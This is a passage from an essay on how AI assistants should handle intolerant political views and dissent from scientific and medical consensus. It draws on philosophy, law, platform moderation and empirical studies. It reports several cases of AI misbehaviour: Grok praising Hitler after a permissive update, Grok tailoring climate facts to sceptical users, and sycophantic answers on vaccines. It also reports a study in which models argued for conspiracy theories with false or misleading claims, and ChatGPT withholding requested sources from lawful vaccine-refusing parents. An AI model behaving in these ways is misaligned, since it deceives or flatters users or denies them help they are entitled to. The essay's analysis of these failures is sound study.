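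Popper claimed a right to use force against movements that reject argument, forbid their followers to listen to it, or teach them to answer it with fists and pistols. Persuasion's *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant* argues that he did not advocate censorship. This is slightly overstated, because he ended the note by saying the law should treat incitement to intolerance and persecution as a crime, like incitement to murder. He didn't explain how to tell such incitement from an intolerant philosophy that should be answered with argument.

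He also didn't say who decides that argument has stopped working, and a government that is losing an argument has an obvious reason to claim that arguing no longer works. The evidence he would use is at least about conduct, such as whether a movement's leaders debate their critics or arm their followers. An AI company can see little of this in a chat.

John Rawls set a similar condition in section 35 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thought an intolerant sect had no right to complain if others denied it liberty, since it would do the same to them. But he thought others could restrict the sect only when they "sincerely and with reason believe" that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. Rawls wanted such beliefs to rest on evidence and reasoning that everyone could accept, so a company's private suspicion of a user would not be enough.

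Rawls expected intolerant sects to soften if they lived under just institutions. Medina, in *Militant Intolerant People* (2010), doubts this, because life on the fringe may make people more radical. He points to Germany's Weimar Republic, where extremists of left and right spoke freely, competed for power and helped bring democracy down. In his later work, Rawls would restrict political speech only in a constitutional crisis, when free institutions can no longer work or protect themselves. By then it may be too late. However, Weimar is weak evidence for censorship. Several German states banned Hitler from speaking in public in the mid-1920s, and courts convicted other Nazis for what they said and printed, but the party still won power.

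### The case against equal tolerance

Herbert Marcuse, a German-American philosopher who had fled the Nazis, thought that Popper's condition had already failed. Marcuse (1965) argued in *Repressive Tolerance* that people can't weigh opinions freely in a society where a few powerful interests control the media, so treating opinions equally helps those that are already dominant. If a magazine prints one report in favour of the FBI and one against it, readers will probably believe the favourable one, because they have heard good things about the FBI all their lives.

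Marcuse's remedy was to tolerate movements from the left and withdraw tolerance from movements from the right. Groups would lose tolerance if they promoted aggression, armament, or racial or religious discrimination, or if they opposed extending social security or medical care. They would lose it before anyone acted, because he thought his whole society was like a theatre in which somebody has just shouted "fire". He made exceptions for private conversation, academic discussion, science and art.

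Marcuse thought that everyone who has learned to think rationally and independently should decide whom to silence, though he accepted that few people would qualify in an indoctrinated society. In a 1968 postscript he admitted that his proposal "already presupposes the radical goal which it seeks to achieve". People fit to decide would exist only after the change that the silencing was meant to bring about.

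His evidence is no better. He thought people could calculate which movements reduce cruelty and misery, and he listed the Chinese Revolution among those that had brought progress, even though the government it produced had recently caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people. A developer that trusted its own calculations could make a similar mistake.

Part of his argument still applies to AI. A handful of companies decide how assistants present political questions, and an answer that gives each view space in proportion to its support tends to favour established opinion. But those companies are the kind of concentrated power he distrusted, and if they withdrew tolerance from anyone, there is little reason to expect it would be from the people he had in mind.

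### What tolerance costs

In *The Difficulty of Tolerance*, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon points out that people influence a society through what they admire, wear, read and teach their children as well as through votes. He calls this informal politics. Scanlon isn't religious, and he would be very unhappy if nearly everyone around him became devout, even if the law still protected his right to stay at home on Sundays. For him, being tolerant involves accepting the risk that others will change society in this way.

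Scanlon thinks people owe each other tolerance because they are fellow citizens, equally entitled to help decide what their society becomes. He gives the example of his own children, who belong to his society as much as he does but may come to want a different kind of society. They could lose their full membership if it depended on agreeing with him.

He does not think this requires people to put up with everything the intolerant do. Stopping them from acting on their beliefs isn't intolerant, and neither is teaching tolerance in state schools. He finds it harder to say whether they should be free to speak, because nobody can reasonably expect a Black family to treat "you should leave or be eliminated" as one more point of view. He concludes that segregationists have a right to be heard as citizens, but that this doesn't give their view a right to be represented.

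An assistant could apply this distinction by leaving segregation out of an overview of current housing policy without treating the segregationist any worse. Scanlon also warns that a ban on hateful speech can become a test of whether society respects the people the speech targets, so that refusing the ban looks like contempt for them. He suggests looking for other ways to show respect. For example, if an assistant serves Black users worse, its developer could fix that before trying to ban every discussion of segregation.

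His argument has limits here. He says that no single system of rights is the right one, so he gives a developer little help in deciding what to tolerate. An AI company, though it may have a billion users, is also closer to a private association, which may exclude people, than to a fellow citizen.

### Imminent violence or hostile aims

Courts have had to set precise limits on tolerance, which philosophers could leave vague. In 1964 Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, invited a television crew to a rally. The crew filmed armed men in hoods, a burning cross and Brandenburg saying that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. An Ohio court sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It held that a state may punish people for advocating violence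 or lawbreaking only if they mean to cause it imminently and are likely to succeed.

European judges can rely on Article 17 of the European Convention on Human Rights, under which nobody may use the Convention's rights to destroy those of others. In the 1970s a Dutch court sentenced Joop Glimmerveen, the leader of a far-right party, to two weeks in prison for possessing leaflets he planned to distribute. In them, the party promised white Dutch people that it would remove Surinamese, Turks and other "guest workers" from the country. Glimmerveen complained that the sentence violated his freedom of expression. In 1979 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints for the Court, rejected the complaint. It found that he wanted to use free speech to pursue racial discrimination, so it did not consider whether the leaflets were likely to cause violence.

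American judges need evidence of what a speech will probably do, while Article 17 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets judges consider what the speaker wants. A speaker's aims are often easier to read from a text than its likely effects, but judging people by their aims can silence a wide range of dissenters. In 1957 the European Commission of Human Rights relied on Article 17 to reject a complaint from the German Communist Party, which West Germany had banned. The European Court of Human Rights now says it applies the article only in exceptional and extreme cases. The British *Grainger* test sets a similar limit by excluding beliefs that conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

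The imminence test would be a poor rule for what an assistant writes, because it protects people from prison, and a refusal is a far milder measure. An assistant that refused only when violence was imminent would have written Glimmerveen's leaflet. But something closer to the American standard makes sense before a company reports a user to the police. OpenAI reserves such referrals for imminent and serious danger.

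### Abhorrent or dangerous?

Govers and colleagues found that people use "extremism" in two senses. Some use it for beliefs far outside what society accepts, which would once have included support for civil rights. Facebook, YouTube and the European Union use it for support for political violence against civilians.

A view may be extreme in just one of these senses. An old man who tells a chatbot that slavery was good for the slaves holds an abhorrent view but may be no danger to anyone. But a call to break into a laboratory and free the animals can get a guard killed, even if most people sympathise with the motive. Popper's and Rawls's conditions concern danger, so abhorrence alone would satisfy neither.

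How dangerous a view is also depends on the power of the people who hold it. Segregation did far more damage in Alabama in 1950, when it was the law and most white voters thought it respectable, than it could as the opinion of one isolated man today. A developer that judged views by how much they disgusted the public would have missed that danger in 1950.

### Views that millions of people hold

Public disgust also varies by country. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that many views AI companies reject are common. About 30% of adults worldwide think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and hitting children at home remains lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. Sixty-seven countries criminalise consensual gay sex, and about a dozen of them can punish it with death. The paper also cites surveys that found majority support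 in several Muslim-majority countries for harsh religious penalties, including death for leaving Islam, and widespread support in India for keeping castes apart.

They conclude that a developer can't simply match its model to what people prefer. A model that followed local opinion would treat being gay as an illness in some countries, and one that didn't would overrule a majority. Instead, they want every model to meet a "floor". The model should aim for competence, meaning advice that works, while staying factually accurate, honest and respectful of the rule of law. Beyond that, it can adapt to local manners and to real trade-offs, such as how much to rely on family in old age.

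Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They estimate that well over two billion adults reject homosexuality, but they appear to count the whole population of each country where a majority rejects it, including the gay people who live there. They also cite surveys in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through *wasta*, or personal connections, is common. This doesn't show that they approve of it, since people who have lost a job to someone with better connections would give the same answer.

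One reply from pluralists, who want AI to reflect the range of human values, is that the floor comes from a Western tradition and isn't neutral. Kazeev and Phan accept that it has a tradition behind it, but argue that it can be checked against something other than opinion. For example, a false claim can be tested against reality, but there is no comparable test for a rule about gender roles. They also acknowledge that leading pluralists already exclude hateful and unreasonable answers, so the two sides are closer than the title suggests.

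Another reply is that an assistant can describe a view without endorsing it. It can tell a student what most Ugandans think about homosexuality, and why, without calling anyone ill. Kazeev and Phan say there is no neutral middle option on such questions. That is true when the assistant recommends something, but much less true when it explains what other people think.

Their floor also may not exclude the views they most want to exclude. They say that its commitments keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation. But an official in apartheid South Africa could have used an accurate, honest and competent assistant to apply the segregation laws predictably. They might answer that their idea of the rule of law requires laws to be impersonal, and that laws which sort people by race are not. That answer relies on a belief in equality, which isn't one of the four items on their list. A developer that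 wants to rule out segregation would do better to say openly that it values people equally.

### Five requests from a segregationist

Suppose a man in Ohio tells an assistant that Black and white Americans should live in separate neighbourhoods and attend separate schools. He hasn't threatened anyone. He then makes five requests. None of the philosophers in the table wrote about AI, so the answers extend what they said about governments and societies.

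| Request | Popper | Rawls | Marcuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the view | Yes, people can't refute a view they don't understand | Yes | Yes, but without a neutral tone |
| State its best case | Yes, while argument still works | Yes, unless liberty is in danger | For study, but not for publication |
| Write recruitment material | No duty to help, and a duty to refuse if it incites persecution | No duty to help | Refuse |
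| Help with a tax form | Yes | Yes | Probably, since he would withdraw speech and assembly, not everyday help |
| Exclude people from a service | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

An AI assistant explaining support for segregation should give segregationists' reasons as they would give them, and describe what segregation did to the people who lived under it. A pupil writing about the 1950s needs the same answer as a segregationist, and the assistant often can't tell which of them is asking.

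To make the best case for segregation, the assistant could draw on freedom of association. It might also mention W. E. B. Du Bois, the Black sociologist and civil rights leader, who argued in 1935 that Black children could do better in good separate schools than in mixed schools where teachers despised them, but it should add that he was not defending laws that force people apart. It should leave out claims that one race is inferior, because they are false and demean people. If the user then asks what the assistant thinks, it can say that segregation was wrong, just as OpenAI wants it to say that slavery was wrong.

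Recruitment material is different because its purpose is to gather people who will act against their neighbours, and the assistant should refuse to write it. Refusing doesn't silence him, since he can write the leaflet himself, and neither Popper nor Rawls thought that tolerating a movement meant working for it. The same rule should apply to a leaflet recruiting for a group that wants to drive white families out of a district. He has a better claim to help with a civil letter asking his congressman to repeal the Fair Housing Act, because there he is asking an elected official, who can say no, to change the law by ordinary means.

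His tax form has nothing to do with race, so the assistant should help him with it as well as it would help anyone else. Giving him worse advice would punish him for an opinion without helping the people he wants to exclude. If the assistant remembers his views from an earlier chat, it shouldn't bring them up.

Finally, he says he runs a 40-room hotel and asks the assistant, acting as his booking agent, to turn away guests whose names sound Black. This would break the Civil Rights Act. The assistant should refuse even where no such law exists, because he is now asking it to carry out segregation rather than discuss a view.

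### When an assistant joins in

xAI's chatbot Grok shows what can happen when a developer loosens its rules carelessly. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public replies on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white hatred. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. Four days later, it apologised and blamed an update that had been live for about 16 hours. The update had told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone and context of the posts it was answering. When users wrote like extremists, Grok wrote like them too.

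This is xAI's own account, and outsiders couldn't check all of it. It shows that a developer can confuse tolerating a user's views with adopting them, though not that every permissive assistant will end up praising Hitler. Popper and Rawls defended people's freedom to hold intolerant opinions, but that freedom gives a company no reason to publish such opinions in its own product's voice. The harm also went beyond the users who provoked Grok, because Jewish users could come across its replies without having asked it anything.

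### Does refusing or engaging reduce extremism?

Research on social media partly supports removing extremists. In 2015 Reddit banned a forum devoted to racism against Black people and another to mocking fat people. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues found in 2017 that many of the forums' members stopped using Reddit, and that those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech there. The researchers could not tell what the members who left did elsewhere. In 2021, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two communities that had moved to their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them. Both became less active, but members of the one that supported Donald Trump showed more signs of radicalisation after the move.

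Some evidence also supports engaging with people who express such views. Dominik Hangartner and colleagues (2021) had accounts reply to 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic messages. Replies that appealed to empathy for the people attacked led users to post slightly fewer such messages over the next four weeks. Warnings about who might see the posts and jokes had no consistent effect. The AI dialogues that Costello and colleagues tested had a larger effect on belief in conspiracy theories, but the participants had agreed to take part, and facts can refute a conspiracy theory more directly than they can refute a wish to live apart from Black people.

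None of these studies tested an AI that refused a segregationist's request. Banning a forum separates its members from an audience and from each other, while a refusal in a private chat does neither. The segregationist may try another chatbot, perhaps one with fewer rules. The evidence is thin, but it gives an assistant some reason to refuse to write the leaflet without ending the conversation, and to ask him what he thinks would happen to the Black families on his street.

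## How should an AI treat dissent from scientific and medical consensus?

Unlike the claim that Black and white people ought to live apart, the claim that vaccinated children are more likely to be autistic can be tested by studies. People may die if they believe a false heterodox claim about medicine. But experts have been wrong too, and somebody had to disagree with them before they found out.

### Who is dissenting?

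People who dispute a scientific or medical consensus differ a lot in what they know and why they speak. Some are minority experts, who have training in a field and reject its majority view. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two Australian doctors, argued in the 1980s that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Peter Duesberg, a distinguished virologist at Berkeley, began arguing in 1987 that HIV does not cause AIDS.

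Patients may dissent because of what has happened to them. In 2011 the large British PACE trial reported that gradually increasing exercise helped people with chronic fatigue syndrome, but many patients said the treatment made them worse. In 2021 NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, stopped recommending fixed increases in exercise. A patient is the best witness to how she felt after exercise, though she knows less about the cause or what would happen to other people. Similarly, a parent who noticed signs of autism soon after a vaccination may well be right about the timing. But those signs often appear at the age when children get several vaccines, so many parents would notice the same thing even if vaccines had no effect.

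Lay contrarians reject a consensus without training in the field or special experience of the subject. Steve Kirsch, an American entrepreneur, complains in *Is AlterAI the only objective AI chatbot?* that developers train most chatbots to follow institutional consensus. He tests their objectivity by asking whether vaccines cause autism. A chatbot can pass only by moving towards his answer, so the test measures agreement with Kirsch. But he is right that most chatbots defer to medical bodies, and users can rarely see how developers made them do so.

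Organised disinformation comes from people who spread doubt for some other purpose. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". Such disinformation can be hard to distinguish from sincere dissent. Mother Jones' *A Clarinetist, a High School Student, and Some Climate Deniers* (2026) describes an AI-assisted paper that denies the oceans are warming. A press release attributed the paper to "leading scientists". Its authors may believe everything they wrote, including their claim that there are too few robotic floats to measure ocean heat, even though the scientists who designed the system chose the number of floats for that purpose.

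An assistant usually can't tell which of these people is typing, because any of them could ask the same question about vaccines. Judging the claim and the request therefore makes more sense than guessing who is asking. Someone who wants 500 invented testimonials from injured patients is asking for help with deception, whatever their motives.

### Mill, ulcers and AIDS

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of dissent in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes they can't be mistaken, though many confident people in history have been wrong. The opinion may be true, or it may be mostly false but contain some truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it will forget why they believe the truth.

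Mill also thought that people are entitled to rely on a belief only if others have been free to refute it and have failed. This supports tolerating critics of a scientific consensus, and also trusting the consensus if those critics had a real chance to overturn it. He expected the number of settled questions to grow as knowledge improved, and thought this would be good for humanity.

Marshall and Warren are often cited as an example of the harm that silencing dissenters could do. Most doctors in the early 1980s blamed ulcers on acid and stress. Warren kept finding curved bacteria in inflamed stomachs, and in 1984 Marshall drank a culture of them and developed gastritis. Ten years later, a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005. If chatbots had existed in 1984 and refused to discuss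 the theory that bacteria caused ulcers, some patients might have waited even longer for a cure. However, The Lancet had already published the findings on the bacteria, so a chatbot would only have needed to report them.

South Africa shows what can happen when a government treats a minority view as equal to the consensus. Thabo Mbeki, who became president in 1999, doubted that HIV causes AIDS. He appointed a panel on which Duesberg and other dissenters debated mainstream scientists, and his government delayed providing antiretroviral drugs. In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (2008), Pride Chigwedere and colleagues estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005. They compared the number of people who got the drugs with the number the government could reasonably have treated, using Botswana and Namibia as a guide. The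 estimate depends on that comparison, but even a third of it would be over 100,000 deaths.

Mill could reply that he defended free discussion, and that Mbeki went wrong by acting on Duesberg's theory, not by letting him state it. The line between discussing a theory and acting on it is less clear for an assistant. A student who asks about the history of the controversy wants to hear both sides, but an HIV-positive man who asks whether to stop taking his pills wants something closer to a doctor's advice. He could die if the assistant answers him as it would answer the student.

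### How often are the rebels right?

People who defend heterodox claims often list rebels whom later research supported, such as Marshall, or Alfred Wegener, who proposed that continents move. Such lists are biased evidence because they include only rebels who turned out to be right. There is no equally famous list of rebels who were wrong, such as Duesberg and the chemists who announced in 1989 that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. To judge how much to trust the next rebel, one needs to know what share of all rebels were right.

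An invented example shows why this share matters. Suppose that people put 1,000 heterodox claims to an assistant, and 20 of them are true. The assistant has some way of screening claims by their evidence, which passes 80% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones:

- true claims that pass: 0.80 × 20 = 16
- false claims that pass: 0.05 × 980 = 49

Only 16 of the 65 claims that pass the screen, about a quarter, are true. That share is much higher than the original 2%, but false claims still outnumber true ones because there were so many of them to begin with. The developer could use the screen in several ways, or not at all.

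| Policy | True claims users can find | False claims users can find | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress every claim | 0 | 0 | Nobody hears the 20 true claims |
| Show only claims that pass | 16 | 49 | Four true claims disappear |
| Present every claim as equal to the consensus | 20 | 980 | Users hear 49 false claims for each true one and can't tell them apart |
| Show every claim and label its evidence | 20, four of them labelled weak | 980, 49 of them labelled promising | Some labels are wrong, and some users ignore labels |

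The best policy depends on the stakes. Showing the 65 claims that pass is better than suppressing everything only if hearing a true claim does at least three times as much good as hearing a false one does harm, since 49 of the 65 are false and 16 are true. Presenting all 1,000 as equal would require a ratio of 49. Presenting every claim as equal might be acceptable for theories about who wrote Shakespeare's plays, but not for theories about HIV.

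The result also depends on how well researchers understand the subject. In a new field, perhaps 200 of 1,000 heterodox claims are true. The same screen would pass 160 true claims and 40 false ones, so four fifths of the claims it passed would be true. A developer should be much more willing to suppress claims about smallpox, which doctors have studied for centuries, than claims about a virus that appeared last year. Even with smallpox, labeling a claim achieves most of what suppressing it would, and lets people discover a mistake.

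An AI system needs accurate information about the state of the evidence to label claims correctly. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* reports a test in which researchers had ChatGPT assess articles that journals had retracted or that had raised serious concerns. None of its 6,510 answers mentioned the retractions or concerns, and it rated most of the articles highly. An assistant that makes such mistakes could label a fraudulent study as strong evidence, so it would need to check for retractions before describing a paper.

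### What the platforms did

On 8 February 2021, Facebook began removing posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped on 26 May, citing continuing investigations into the virus's origin, and on the same day President Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to look into it. Nobody had proved that the virus was man-made, but Facebook had banned the claim while the question was still unsettled.

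YouTube's rules covered more claims and lasted longer. In May 2020 it banned claims about COVID-19 that contradicted the World Health Organization or local health authorities. In September 2021 it extended its rules to other approved vaccines and banned the claim that they cause autism. It dropped the last of its separate COVID-19 rules in December 2024. In September 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, told Congress that people YouTube had banned under COVID-19 rules that no longer applied could return.

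By then a dispute over who was responsible for such removals had reached the US Supreme Court. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to delete posts, many of them about the pandemic. On 26 June 2024 the Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. They had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own judgment, had probably caused the removals, or that the officials were likely to cause more. The Court therefore didn't decide when official pressure on a platform becomes censorship. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal officials not to take part in unconstitutional censorship, but another president could revoke that order.

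A chatbot user would find it even harder to win such a case. A person whose post disappears at least knows which post it was, but someone who gets a cautious answer about vaccines would have to prove that officials had pressured the developer and that the answer would otherwise have been different.

One of the five users was Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor who had opposed lockdowns. In 2025 he became director of the National Institutes of Health. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary the same year. Meta had removed his Instagram account in February 2021 for false claims about COVID-19 and vaccines. If a developer had defined dissent as disagreement with health officials, some of the people it counted as dissenters in 2021 would have been the officials by 2025.

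### When officials leave the consensus

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, used to state that research had found no link between vaccines and autism. HealthDay's *Health experts alarmed after CDC revises autism webpage* (2025) reports that the agency changed its page on 19 November 2025 to call the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out a link. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told The New York Times that he had ordered the change himself. According to POZ, an American health magazine, nobody consulted the CDC's developmental disability group.

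Scientists elsewhere had not changed their minds. Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) reports that the American Academy of Pediatrics counted more than 40 high-quality studies in seven countries, covering over 5.6 million people. Expansión's *El movimiento antivacunas en EU pasa de las teorías de la conspiración* (2026) reports that the WHO repeated in December that there is no causal link between vaccines and autism. The theory that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism came from a 1998 study that a journal later retracted because it contained falsified data.

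The CDC's new sentence is misleading because no study can rule out an effect of every size. Studies can only show how large an effect could be. In 2019 Anders Hviid and colleagues followed 657,461 Danish children and found that those who had the MMR vaccine were 7% less likely to receive an autism diagnosis, with a margin of error from 15% less likely to 2% more likely. A sceptic can fairly object that this study tested only one vaccine. But in 2025 another Danish study, of about 1.2 million children, found no increase in autism among those who had received more aluminium from early vaccines.

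A model told to follow the national health agency would have had to change its answer overnight without any new discovery. YouTube's 2020 formula would not have helped, because it referred to both local authorities and the WHO, which now contradict each other. A model is safer relying on what independent researchers have found, and treating an agency's statement as evidence of those researchers' view only when the agency's own scientists have reviewed it in the usual way. This rule doesn't always favour caution or the WHO. In March 2020 the WHO told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. That July, 239 scientists publicly disagreed, and the WHO later accepted that they were right.

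The White House launched the chatbot America.gov in autumn 2026, promising answers only from official sources. CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* reports that Céline Gounder, a doctor and journalist, sent it 37 questions. When asked about vaccines and autism, it said that CDC pages contradict each other, quoted both versions and declined to choose between them. The answer was honest about the CDC's inconsistency, but it didn't tell parents whether vaccines cause autism.

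According to its replies to Gounder, the America.gov chatbot ranks the agency that runs a programme first and the most recent official source second. This rule produced a wrong answer on hepatitis B. In December 2025 the CDC stopped recommending the vaccine for every newborn, but in March 2026 a federal judge suspended the change, which restored the old recommendation. Gounder asked about the newborn dose in three ways, and each time the chatbot's answer relied on the December documents and omitted the court order.

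An assistant can avoid much of this confusion by separating what an agency says from what the evidence shows. If a user asks what the CDC recommends, the assistant should report the agency's position and any ruling that affects it. If she asks whether vaccines cause autism, it should give the scientific answer, then explain that the CDC's page now differs and how that came about.

### How assistants answer now

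Commercial assistants mostly hold to the consensus on vaccines. In October 2026, after more than 1,000 measles cases in Pennsylvania that year, *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) reported an informal test by a health research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. ChatGPT recommended the vaccine, said it does not cause autism, and explained what each ingredient was for.

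ChatGPT was less helpful when the testers posed as parents who had already decided to refuse the vaccine. When they asked for papers on its risks, ChatGPT said it would separate papers on real side effects from those that later research had contradicted, but listed none. When they asked what to tell a doctor in support of their decision, it suggested bringing the child's medical history. It did find a practice that accepts unvaccinated children. Pennsylvania lets parents decline school vaccinations on religious or strong ethical grounds, so the requests were lawful. ChatGPT could have listed the papers, including those on fever-related seizures, a real but uncommon side effect, and said plainly that measles is far more dangerous. The child has no say in the decision, which is a good reason to state the risk clearly but not to withhold sources from the parent.

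Politeness can cause the opposite failure. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), gives the example of a user who asks how vaccines cause autism. A sycophantic assistant mentions "various theories" and calls the science complex and still debated. A better one says that scientists strongly reject the link and offers to explain why. The sycophantic answer sounds more respectful, but someone who relied on it could make a bad decision.

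*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested whether AI systems adapt the facts to a user's politics. In 7,500 conversations with six systems, scripted users revealed randomly assigned political identities before asking about a topic. On climate change, five of the systems gave the same answer whoever asked, but Grok's answers moved towards the views of sceptical users. A conservative who asks about sea levels before buying a house gets worse service from such a system because of his politics, even if he likes the answer.

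Assistants are weaker on less well-known subjects. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) reports that in February 2025, researchers asked five popular chatbots health questions that attract misinformation, and two experts judged 49.6% of the answers problematic. Answers about vaccines and cancer were the best, and answers about nutrition and athletic performance were the worst. The models are old now, but the pattern makes sense, since doctors have written far more rebuttals of vaccine myths than of dubious diets.

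KFF, an American health research organisation, polled 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that 35% of those who used AI for health information every week believed that the MMR vaccine causes autism, compared with 20% of those who never did. The link remained after KFF allowed for age, race, education and party. The result suggests that accurate answers haven't been enough to correct the belief, but it doesn't show that chatbots spread it, because people who distrust doctors may be more likely to ask a chatbot.

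### Can an AI talk people out of a false belief?

The best-known evidence that an AI can talk people out of conspiracy beliefs is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which reported that belief fell by 20% on average. Americans who believed a conspiracy theory described it, gave their evidence and rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which was told to change their minds by answering their particular evidence. The control groups discussed an unrelated topic, and their belief fell by only 1% to 3%. The debate with GPT-4 Turbo took about eight minutes, and its effect had not significantly faded two months later.

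The journal *Science* later issued a formal warning about the paper because the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and a coding error had added spurious rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second, and the average effect was still about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the result in two separate experiments.

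Follow-up studies, several by members of the same team, have extended the finding. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, with 955 participants, found that the method also worked when people thought they were talking to a human. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested it on 789 people within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested it on 1,224 people in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

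Most believers still believed after the 20% fall. In the original analysis of the first study, only about 27% of those who debated the AI ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale. The psychologist Robbie Sutton told Science News that the needs that draw people to conspiracy theories remain. TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?* describes an HPV vaccine trial in which a chatbot did about as well as standard leaflets at first. After 45 days, parents who had read the leaflets were more likely to intend to vaccinate their children than those who had used the chatbot.

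The larger worry is that the same method can spread false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. The models had permission to lie except where the table shows otherwise.

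| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | up 13.6 points | down 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | up 11.9 | down 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | up 4.6 | down 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | up 23.2 | down 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | up 16.1 | down 25.3 | 88.6% |
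| Grok 4 | up 20.9 | down 18.5 | 82.1% |

Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against a theory when researchers told it to promote it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Correcting the false claims afterwards undid the damage done by the other models. But participants often couldn't tell when an AI was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and more cooperative than the one that argued against the theories.

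Requiring accuracy weakened the promotion of conspiracies but didn't stop it, because a model can mislead people with true statements, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. The CDC's sentence about what studies haven't ruled out works in much the same way. It would pass a check of individual facts, so a developer also needs to test whether the whole answer leaves people with a true belief.

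These results give dissenters a reason to want limits on persuasion even when the AI is right. Unlike the participants in the 2024 study, a user who asks about the moon landing hasn't agreed to eight minutes of expert persuasion. Also, some conspiracy theories are true. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories in the 2026 experiments as false and 2% as true, and an AI that argued against all of them would have misled people about the 2%. An assistant should correct a false claim and give its reasons, then let the user decide whether to continue.

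### Judging a dissenting expert

An assistant that labels claims by their evidence needs a way to assess experts who disagree. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson could do this without being able to judge the science directly. He suggested five things to check: how well each expert answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, each expert's credentials, any interests or biases that might distort their judgement, and how often they have been right before.

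Goldman warned against simply counting supporters. If 500 doctors sign a petition because they trust one professor, their signatures add almost no evidence beyond the professor's opinion. Another expert's agreement is evidence only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. The 40 studies of vaccines and autism are strong evidence partly because separate teams in seven countries conducted them and could have found something else.

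Credentials would have misled anyone comparing Marshall with Duesberg. In 1984 Marshall was a young doctor with few supporters, while Duesberg would soon join the US National Academy of Sciences. Later evidence supported Marshall but not Duesberg. Other laboratories looked for Marshall's bacteria and found them. By the late 1990s, drugs that suppress HIV were keeping AIDS patients alive, which is hard to explain if HIV is harmless, as Duesberg claimed. A model could likewise look for independent attempts to repeat a dissenter's result, and say so if nobody has tried.

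An AI can state the consensus and how strong it is, then describe the dissent and the evidence for it. This avoids false balance, which is as much a danger in science and medicine as in politics, and still lets people find the minority view.

| Question | Consensus and its strength | Dissent and its evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do vaccines cause autism? | No. Very strong, from large studies by separate teams in several countries | Campaigners and, since 2025, the CDC's page say a link remains possible. A journal retracted the study behind the MMR theory |
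| Do bacteria cause ulcers? (asked in 1984) | No, doctors blame acid and stress. Moderate, since few have looked for bacteria | Two Australian doctors have found bacteria in most of the ulcer patients they examined, and other laboratories can check |
| Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory? | None. Many virologists favour spread from animals | Some intelligence agencies favour a laboratory accident, mostly with low confidence, and have published little direct evidence |
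| Will steadily increasing exercise help my chronic fatigue syndrome? | NICE advises against fixed increases. Moderate, and some specialists disagree | Those specialists cite trials such as PACE, while many patients report getting worse |

The answer should also address the user's reasons. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes an analysis of earlier studies in which examining specific dates and figures changed more minds than general advice to be sceptical. Offering another explanation of the same events also helped. For a parent whose child changed after a vaccination, that would mean taking the timing seriously and explaining when signs of autism usually appear.

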